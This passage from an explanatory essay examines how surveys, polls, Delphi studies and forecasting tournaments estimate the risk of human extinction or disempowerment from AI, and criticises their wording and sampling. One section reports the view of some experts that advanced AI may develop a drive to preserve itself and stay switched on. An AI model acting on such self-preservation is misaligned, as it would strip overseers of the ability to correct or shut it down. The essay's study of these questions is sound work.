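An audience at Harvard moved the other way in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, for example that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience had the last 13 minutes.

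Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report what listeners thought before and after a talk. About 180 people came, of whom 129 completed an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 completed one afterwards. The analysis covers the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, so it can track individuals' views, unlike the Toronto vote.

In the main question, people estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges. Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range, so 40–60% counted as 50%. The mean calculated this way rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer rose by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Most people (54) gave the same answer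 both times, while 29 went up and 6 went down.

| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The remaining person had never heard of the topic and moved up. The pattern is clear for newcomers, but among self-described experts it consists of two people, each of whom probably dropped by a single range. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the objections about language models, but they describe the evidence as weak. The familiarity groups are also flawed because the survey asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion may have changed how much people thought they had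 known.

For the overall rise, Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which sounds overwhelming. Of the 35 people who moved, 29 moved up, or about 83%. The ratio compares the probability of that split if each mover had an 83% chance of going up with its probability if each had an even chance:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

So coincidence is a poor explanation. But the calculation doesn't show why people changed their estimates, since social pressure would produce the same ratio as good arguments. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard a talk about extinction may have felt they ought to give a higher answer, even anonymously. They still interpret the results as real changes of belief, partly because people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. The correlation between the two was modest (0.29), and a persuasive speaker can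 make listeners more confident whether or not the speaker is right.

The wide ranges also add noise, because a move from 59% to 61% counts as a rise of 20 points and a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so the rise could come entirely from people who now expect humanity to lose control but survive. It also assumes that nobody restrains the companies, which makes the answers higher than people's overall estimates, at least for those who expect governments to step in.

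These listeners were unusual even before the talk. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Soares is also an author of both the book and the study, and he gave the talk whose effect the study measures. Kestin led the conversation. They published the exact questions and a frank list of weaknesses, which helps, but a repeat by people with no stake in the event would be stronger evidence.

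### What a vote before and after can show

Votes taken before and after an event show how many people changed their answers, and in which direction, if the same people vote both times and the organisers keep the individual answers. The Harvard survey has these paired answers for 89 people. Only totals are available for the Toronto vote, and an unknown part of the audience dropped out between the two votes, so it can't show how many people changed their answers.

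Neither event had a comparison group. To measure the effect of Soares's arguments, researchers would need similar people to answer the same questions after spending the hour on something else or hearing the same case from a worse speaker. Some of these people would change their answers just because they had thought about the question for longer. Nobody questioned either audience again months later, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted.

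The two events used different formats and asked different questions, so their results should not be read as rival verdicts on AI. In Toronto, two speakers on each side had equal time, and the audience voted yes or no on a motion that did not mention probability. At Harvard, one advocate faced a questioner, and the audience chose a probability under a stated condition. A listener whose estimate fell from 60% to 20% might still vote yes in Toronto, while the Harvard poll would record a large drop. Votes like these measure persuasion, and persuasive speakers can be wrong. Structured exchanges, in which experts write down their reasons and answer each other's evidence over weeks, are a better way to find out why a disagreement persists.

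### Two experiments on extinction and present harms

Researchers can supply the missing comparison group by randomly assigning people to different versions of a question. Schubert, Caviola and Faber did this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), which tested Parfit's comparison of wars on members of the public. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Then they asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

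In the basic version, only about 23% chose the second difference, as Parfit did. Most of the others agreed that extinction would be the worst outcome but didn't think the second difference was the bigger one. The share roughly doubled when the researchers changed the victims to an animal species (44%) or had the catastrophe sterilise people instead of killing them (47%). It reached 50% when they reminded people to think about the long-term consequences, and 77% when they added that survivors would build a far better world.

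These differences suggest that most people think first of the immediate suffering and death, and that many give weight to the future once somebody mentions it. Their first answers were therefore not settled moral views. The experiment wasn't about AI, but it is relevant to how audiences understand AI warnings. A speaker who follows Parfit may regard the step from "most people die" to "everyone dies" as the most important part of the claim, but most listeners, unless prompted, will think the two outcomes are about equally terrible. This may be one reason newspapers and their readers so easily swap "catastrophe" and "extinction".

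Hoes and Gilardi tested Mitchell's complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and disinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or praised its benefits, and then rated their concern about various dangers.

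Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. The catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which is strong evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about institutions, which do have limited resources. A parliamentary committee that uses its only hearing of the month on superintelligence can't use it on biased hiring software, and an experiment with headlines can't detect that effect. Mitchell's complaint may be right about committees and research budgets, though it seems wrong about readers.

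### Polls of the general public

Several polls have used the extinction statement of May 2023 word for word. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. At Soares's talk in 2026, agreement rose from 93% beforehand to 96% afterwards, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

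Each poll was of a different group of people, so the sharp fall and then sharp rise in these figures over time may not reflect changes in concern. Kestin and Soares, who collected the figures, say that advances in AI since 2023 may partly explain the gap between their audience and that year's voters. But the difference between randomly chosen voters and people who attend a talk on extinction could easily explain all of it. Agreement with the statement is also a poor measure of fear, because the statement gives no probability.

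The Pew Research Center has asked US adults the same question each year: does the growing use of AI in daily life make them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, then stayed almost level, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. This is good evidence that general unease rose quickly and levelled off, but it doesn't show whether fear of extinction did the same, since people may be concerned about AI because of jobs, privacy or their children's homework.

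Questions about human survival have varied more in their wording. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In September 2026, a Quinnipiac poll included in Our World in Data's comparison of surveys found 73% somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The later question was broader, because it covered what AI could do, not only what it will do, and threats to survival, not only extinction. Some people who said no in 2023 might have said yes to the later question even then, so the 27-point difference may overstate the rise in concern.

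Fear may well have grown too. The Quinnipiac poll came in the same month as the warnings from Anthropic's staff. Pollsters could cheaply separate the effect of growing fear from that of the changed wording by giving half of a new sample the 2023 wording and the other half the 2026 wording.

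## What surveys of AI researchers ask and find

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences almost the same questions in a series called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. This makes the results easier to compare over time than polls of the public, whose wording changes more. The often-repeated claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction comes from this series.

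Katja Grace, who leads the project, ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest published results are from October 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported them in January 2024 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a revised version under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. At the end of that month, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but they do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

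The best survey evidence on researchers' views is three years old, and AI has advanced faster than the respondents expected. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22 years. By September 2026, there were already reports of OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics.

### Three versions of the extinction question

Grace's team asked each respondent for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using one of three questions chosen at random. The questions differed in the cause and the time span.

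| Cause | Time span | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances | none | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI | none | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| future AI advances | next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could end in disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of those ways together. Yet the people asked about losing control gave a mean answer about three points higher, a larger gap than chance would usually produce with samples of this size. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

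The 100-year limit made less difference, lowering the mean by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Either the respondents expected most of the danger within a century or they paid little attention to the limit.

Everyone also answered a more general question, which assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%.

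That is surprisingly low, because the question is conditional on the powerful technology arriving, and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment. The answers ought to be higher than those in the table, unless people expect most of the danger to come from weaker AI. The most likely explanation is the format. People sharing out 100 points have to leave room for good outcomes, which they can forget about when giving a single probability of disaster.

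### How the same answers give 5% and 16.2%

The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order. The mean is their sum divided by their number, so a few very high answers can pull it far above the median. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities:

0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 45%, 70%

The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2%. The two most worried people contribute 115 of those 162 points. If the last person lowered their answer from 70% to 30%, the mean would fall to 12.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

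The real answers were similarly lopsided, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 23 points. The median shows what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean suits a reader who has no idea which researchers are right and wants to give every answer equal weight. But few researchers hold the mean view of 16.2%, and quoting either figure alone hides how strongly they disagree.

### Extinction and disempowerment in one answer

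The questions combine extinction and disempowerment, so nobody can tell from the answers how likely researchers think each one is. A researcher would answer 5% if they saw a 5% chance that everyone dies and no chance of disempowerment, but also if they saw a 4.9% chance that people live on permanently under AI rule and a 0.1% chance that they die.

Extinction alone can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment, so the median probability of extinction alone among the 1,321 people who answered the first version is at most 5%, and it could be far lower. The news reports of January 2024 nevertheless reported the result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

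Grace chose the broad wording because she is interested in outcomes that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. She listed the ambiguity among the survey's most serious weaknesses in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and conceded that simplifying the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead. She also saw some evidence that literal extinction makes up a small part of the total probability, since some respondents wrote in other dangers and, in her experience, AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. A survey could settle this with one extra question, by asking separately for the probability of extinction and of outcomes that some people survive.

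### What moved between 2016 and 2023

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, mean | not asked | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| The same through loss of control, mean | not asked | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Year with even odds of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
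| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Answers to the direct questions about extinction and disempowerment did not measurably change between 2022 and 2023. The medians stayed at 5% and 10%, and the means moved in opposite directions by about a percentage point or less. Only 149 and 162 people answered these questions in 2022, so a real change of three or four percentage points in either direction could have gone undetected.

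On the general question, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% probability fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, which is too large a drop to be chance. The average probability of extremely good outcomes also fell slightly. It isn't clear why answers to the direct questions didn't fall too. One possible reason is dropout, since the direct questions came at the end and only 73% of those who started the 2022 survey finished it, against 95% in 2023. If the more worried people were likelier to quit in 2022, the remaining answers from that year would be too low, which could hide a fall. If the less worried people were likelier to quit, those answers would be too high, and the lack of a fall would be harder to explain.

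The steady median of 5% since 2016 is weaker evidence of steady opinion than it seems, because many people answer exactly 5%. Grace calculated that in 2023 even the 45th percentile, the answer that 45% of people are at or below, was 5%. A good number of researchers could therefore become more or less worried without changing the median.

In a single year, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, after shifting by only one year in the previous six. Hinton and Bengio also shortened their timelines in this period and became publicly alarmed, but researchers as a group did not raise their estimates of disaster. Expecting AI sooner is compatible with not raising those estimates, because most versions of the question have no time limit, and a disaster that comes sooner isn't automatically more likely. However, anyone who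 thinks earlier arrival leaves too little time to make AI safe should have raised their estimate.

Even the shift in timing depends on wording. When Grace's team asked about full automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, respondents gave even odds of it happening by 2116, almost 70 years later than for all tasks, although the two events are nearly the same. The team says it doesn't know why the answers differ.

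### Who answers, who pays and what the questions suggest

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from several researchers soon after the preprint came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who already expect doom, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist.

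If many people had done as Dietterich did, the results would be too pessimistic. The published figures allow a rough check. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing. If all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, including them would lower the share of people giving it at least 5% from 58% to about 49%. People like Dietterich could therefore shift the result a little, but the worry would still be widespread.

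Grace's team had 18,459 working email addresses, and about 15,000 recipients never opened the survey. Grace argues that most of them couldn't have known what the survey would ask, because the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". The team also offered $50 for taking part, which raised the response rate in a trial. The final response rate was 15%, which is ordinary for a survey sent to so many people.

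Her best argument concerns respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of AI, and their median was also 5%. The median among those who had thought about these effects a lot was 9%. Committed pessimists are therefore unlikely to have produced the headline figure. Other biases are still possible, since uninterested people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't.

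Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell who debated in Toronto), ignored her invitation to take the survey. She suspected that the people who reply are more junior and have less email to answer. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average. But seniority barely affected the answers. Among respondents with that many citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Mitchell also complained that the survey left out AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have ranked the dangers differently.

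Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the survey. Scientific American points to AI Impacts' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long treated AI as a threat to human survival. Grace answered in 2025 that funding for such work had been easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias only to reintroduce it for the donors. That is a fair defence of the numbers, but less of an answer to the charge that donors who worry about extinction will pay for surveys about extinction, while nobody pays for an equally large survey about, say, discrimination.

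Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions ask respondents to speculate about extinction without specifying a mechanism. The loss-of-control version loosely specifies one, and it drew the highest estimates of the three. So adding detail might not lower the estimates, although describing a full chain of events might.

The team also asked 1,345 people how much concern eleven dangers deserve over the next 30 years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulated public opinion (79%) and dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%). A researcher who gives extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance may well spend more time worrying about false information, such as deepfakes.

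Dietterich's last objection was that most respondents had not done a careful risk analysis. Grace largely agrees. She describes the forecasts as rough estimates and notes that experts give inconsistent answers to differently framed questions. She still considers them useful because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and thousands of answers show otherwise. The survey is good evidence that some people in the field are worried, but much weaker evidence that the true risk is 5% or 16%.

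### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 111 AI experts rated statements about the beliefs behind such numbers. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off if it misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. LeCun's position is close to the tool view, and Hinton's is close to the agent view.

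The least worried experts knew the least about research on AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This concept is the basis of Hinton's warning that AI may develop subgoals such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain such concepts better.

That may be good advice, but the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. The survey also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field was affiliated with.

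The two camps are closer than their leaders make them sound. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so some must have agreed with both statements. The two statements are consistent, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

### A lower threshold for catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reported much higher probabilities. Experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, took part in a Delphi study from September to November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

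For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity. They rated only risks within their own expertise.

| Level | Deaths or casualties | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | more than 1 million | more than $100 billion |

The scale also had two milder levels, negligible and minor. The catastrophic level also included harms not measured in deaths or money, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

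One million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity. A global catastrophe, as the forecasters defined it, would kill about 800 times as many people, while an outcome could count as catastrophic in the Delphi study even if it killed no one. The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and some of them must have had harms other than a million deaths in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that harms meeting the different thresholds may not be equally bad.

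The experts' highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. For these estimates, they assumed that governments and companies would add no new safeguards. When they instead assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts, the first two estimates fell to 12% and the third to 11%, and every risk still had an estimated chance of at least 5%. Each expert had to imagine what those efforts would be.

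Adding up the 24 probabilities would be a mistake because the risks overlap (a bioweapon designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons), and one event could involve several of them. The experts never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe. Many of them nominated themselves or were recommended by colleagues, so they may worry more than other people in the field.

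### The people who work on the problem

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

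The median is five times that of the AI researchers in 2023, but the difference is weak evidence that expert opinion has hardened. People choose to work on preventing a disaster because they think it might happen, and the organisers chose whom to invite. The question also differed in that it had a deadline and didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or a natural pandemic would count too.

Some respondents' comments indicate how much of the 25% may involve survivors. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad. Another thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One would not count a future in which human preferences still have a major influence, even if present-day humans are gone. Another would count a future only if it preserves few or none of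 our values.

Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. This doesn't mean they consider a misaligned takeover unlikely, since the question was about where extra money would help most.

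### Putting the question to language models

On 6 November 2026, a psychologist in Jena sent the first version of AI Impacts' question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 researchers.

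The models produce unusually similar numbers, and the method explains only part of this agreement. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, while each researcher answered once. Averaging narrows the spread by roughly a fifth, but the researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models' did.

Their agreement is weaker evidence than 241 independent estimates would be. Developers train language models on much of the same text, which may well include the published results of the 2023 survey, and then adjust how the models answer. Of the explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The 10% figure therefore probably summarizes what people have written about AI risk, and adding it to the human estimates would count some of those estimates twice.

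More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical figure rising from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. Kauk considers whether capable models might have some information about their own abilities, but the data don't show this. A simpler possibility is that expensive models have learned more of the literature on AI risk. Researchers could test this by excluding published estimates from a model's training data and checking whether its answers change.

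The results matter more for how they may affect people's opinions. Someone who asks a chatbot how likely AI is to end in disaster will probably hear a figure near 10%, whichever model they use, and may think researchers agree on it, though they don't. The figure also covers both extinction and disempowerment, a flaw carried over from the original question.

Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, though their answers were closer together. A rise would not have shown that any model had changed its estimate, because each new model is a different respondent.

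### Different people in different years

The surveys of people have the same problem. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at two conferences. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at five conferences or in one journal. Grace's team found that researchers from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the rest. The two surveys can therefore be used to compare the profession's views across the two years, but they can't show how any one researcher's views changed.

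The share of researchers who hold a view can change without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 40% of a field's 1,000 researchers give disaster at least a 10% chance. A year later, 1,000 newcomers have joined, 60% of whom hold that view, so the overall share has risen to 50%. The share can also stay the same while individuals change their minds, if equal numbers switch in each direction, as may have happened in the Toronto vote.

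Comparing separate surveys is even riskier. Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 survey by another team, which asked researchers who had published at the two original conferences about the same "extremely bad" outcome and got a median of 2%. In date order, the medians from 2016 to 2023 are 5%, 2%, 5% and 5%. Differences in who answered could produce this sequence even if researchers did not become less worried in 2019 and more worried afterwards.

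Two more recent figures are also hard to compare, because they cover different things. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that somewhat or much slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The 2023 question was about the speed of AI progress in general, whereas the newer figure concerns only the most advanced systems and includes people who want to stop. Support for slowing AI may well have grown that much, but these two figures are not enough to show it.

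Different groups can give very different answers to nearly the same question. Kestin and Soares surveyed a Harvard audience before a talk, using a lightly adapted version of AI Impacts' question, and the median answer was near 50%. To find out whether experts change their minds, researchers have to survey the same experts again. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with a panel whose ninth survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, ran in May and June 2026.

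## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

In 2022, three years before it started that panel, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked separately about catastrophe and extinction, whereas AI Impacts combines extinction and disempowerment in one question. The tournament's results therefore show how likely participants thought it was that a catastrophe would leave survivors. The institute also wanted to know whether people who disagree about the risk can change each other's minds.

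### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. From June to October 2022, in four stages, they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and refined both in teams. In their write-up of the AI results, Hadshar and the institute define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as humanity dying out or the world's population falling below 5,000. A disaster with 4,000 survivors would therefore count as extinction, even if their descendants repopulated the Earth.

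The organisers couldn't reward people for being right about 2100, because nobody will know the answer until then. For forecasts beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and were scored on how accurate those predictions were. The organisers hoped that people who can predict what other careful people believe are also good judges of the evidence. Some evidence links this skill to accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the link holds over decades. Participants could also win prizes for giving good written reasons for their forecasts.

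People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The five best-scoring AI experts had a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. Five people is a small sample, so this is only weak evidence that better judges worry less. Superforecasters also outscored experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

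### How often a catastrophe leaves survivors

The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The totals for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the figures for single causes come from Hadshar.

| Forecasters and cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, all causes | 20% | 6% | 30% |
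| Superforecasters, all causes | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| AI experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

The last column is roughly the chance that a catastrophe, if it happens, kills nearly everyone. It is approximate because it divides one median by another, and the typical person's own ratio may differ. Even the AI experts seem to have thought that about three in four AI catastrophes would not kill nearly everyone.

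Superforecasters ranked the risks from AI and nuclear weapons differently depending on the outcome. They considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons.

The ratio also rises over time. For the period up to 2030, it was about 6% among AI experts and 1% among superforecasters. Subtracting the forecasts for 2050 from those for 2100 gives the risk in the second half of the century:

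- AI experts: 7 points of catastrophe and 1.9 of extinction, a ratio of 27%;
- superforecasters: 1.4 points of catastrophe and 0.35 of extinction, a ratio of 25%.

For those later decades, the experts thought an AI catastrophe was five times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups' forecasts implied almost the same chance that such a catastrophe would end in extinction. They disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

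After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. Changing the condition and the time span multiplied the superforecasters' figure by 13 without anyone having to change their mind. Part of the increase may be because the follow-up question didn't say that AI had to cause the extinction.

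Although the superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk, both groups assigned AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on any of these risks. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded in 2022 even though they thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall.

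### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, several participants blamed the format. One usually waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. This participant also never formed a connection with their team of about a dozen people, most of whom used anonymous usernames. Another had often changed their mind in conversation, but possibly never through written comments, and had wanted to set up calls.

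A reader added that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who joined were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap in their forecasts may therefore reflect who signed up rather than what experts in general learn from studying the dangers.

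### What had come true by 2025

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

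Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, so the experts are not necessarily more reliable about extinction. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. People who expect all technology to advance quickly would do well on the AI questions and badly on the hydrogen question.

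The institute also found no meaningful correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule of predicting no change, though many of the questions favoured that rule because they were about unlikely events or slow trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. That is a reason to prefer a group's median to any one person's estimate, but it doesn't show which group's median to trust.

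The errors about AI weaken the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk in one respect, because it depended partly on doubts that AGI would arrive in time. For anyone who shared their other views but now considers AGI by 2070 almost certain, the relevant estimate is their conditional one of 1%. That is still only a third of the AI experts' 3% estimate, which didn't assume AGI.

A better comparison will be possible in 2030, when many more questions resolve. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists.

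### Percentages and odds

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose answers varied greatly with the format of the question. When they gave percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. AI researchers' median for extinction or disempowerment through AI was also 5%.

In a follow-up survey, the organisers first listed ten example probabilities, from 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails to 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median estimates were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The estimate for all causes had been 5%, or 1 in 20, so it fell by a factor of 750,000.

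The graduates can't have become that much less worried between the surveys. Many of them probably wanted to say that extinction is possible but very unlikely. Someone who thinks in percentages may write 1% or 2% for that, because everyday percentages are rarely smaller. Someone who has just read that the lifetime risk of dying from lightning is 1 in 300,000 may write a number in the millions. The examples could have lowered the answers just as the percentage format raised them, so the odds aren't necessarily closer to what people believe. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving people the same examples in both formats.

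Nobody has shown how strongly the format affected the tournament. One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect there because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that an effect could be a thousand times smaller and still transform the results. The superforecasters, at least, were willing to give tiny percentages, and their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. AI researchers who answer a survey once, without practice in working with probabilities, may be more susceptible to the format, and any distortion in their percentages will carry over into calculations of expected deaths that use them.

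### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the two sides had not spent enough time on each other's arguments. The institute tested this with a smaller group in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

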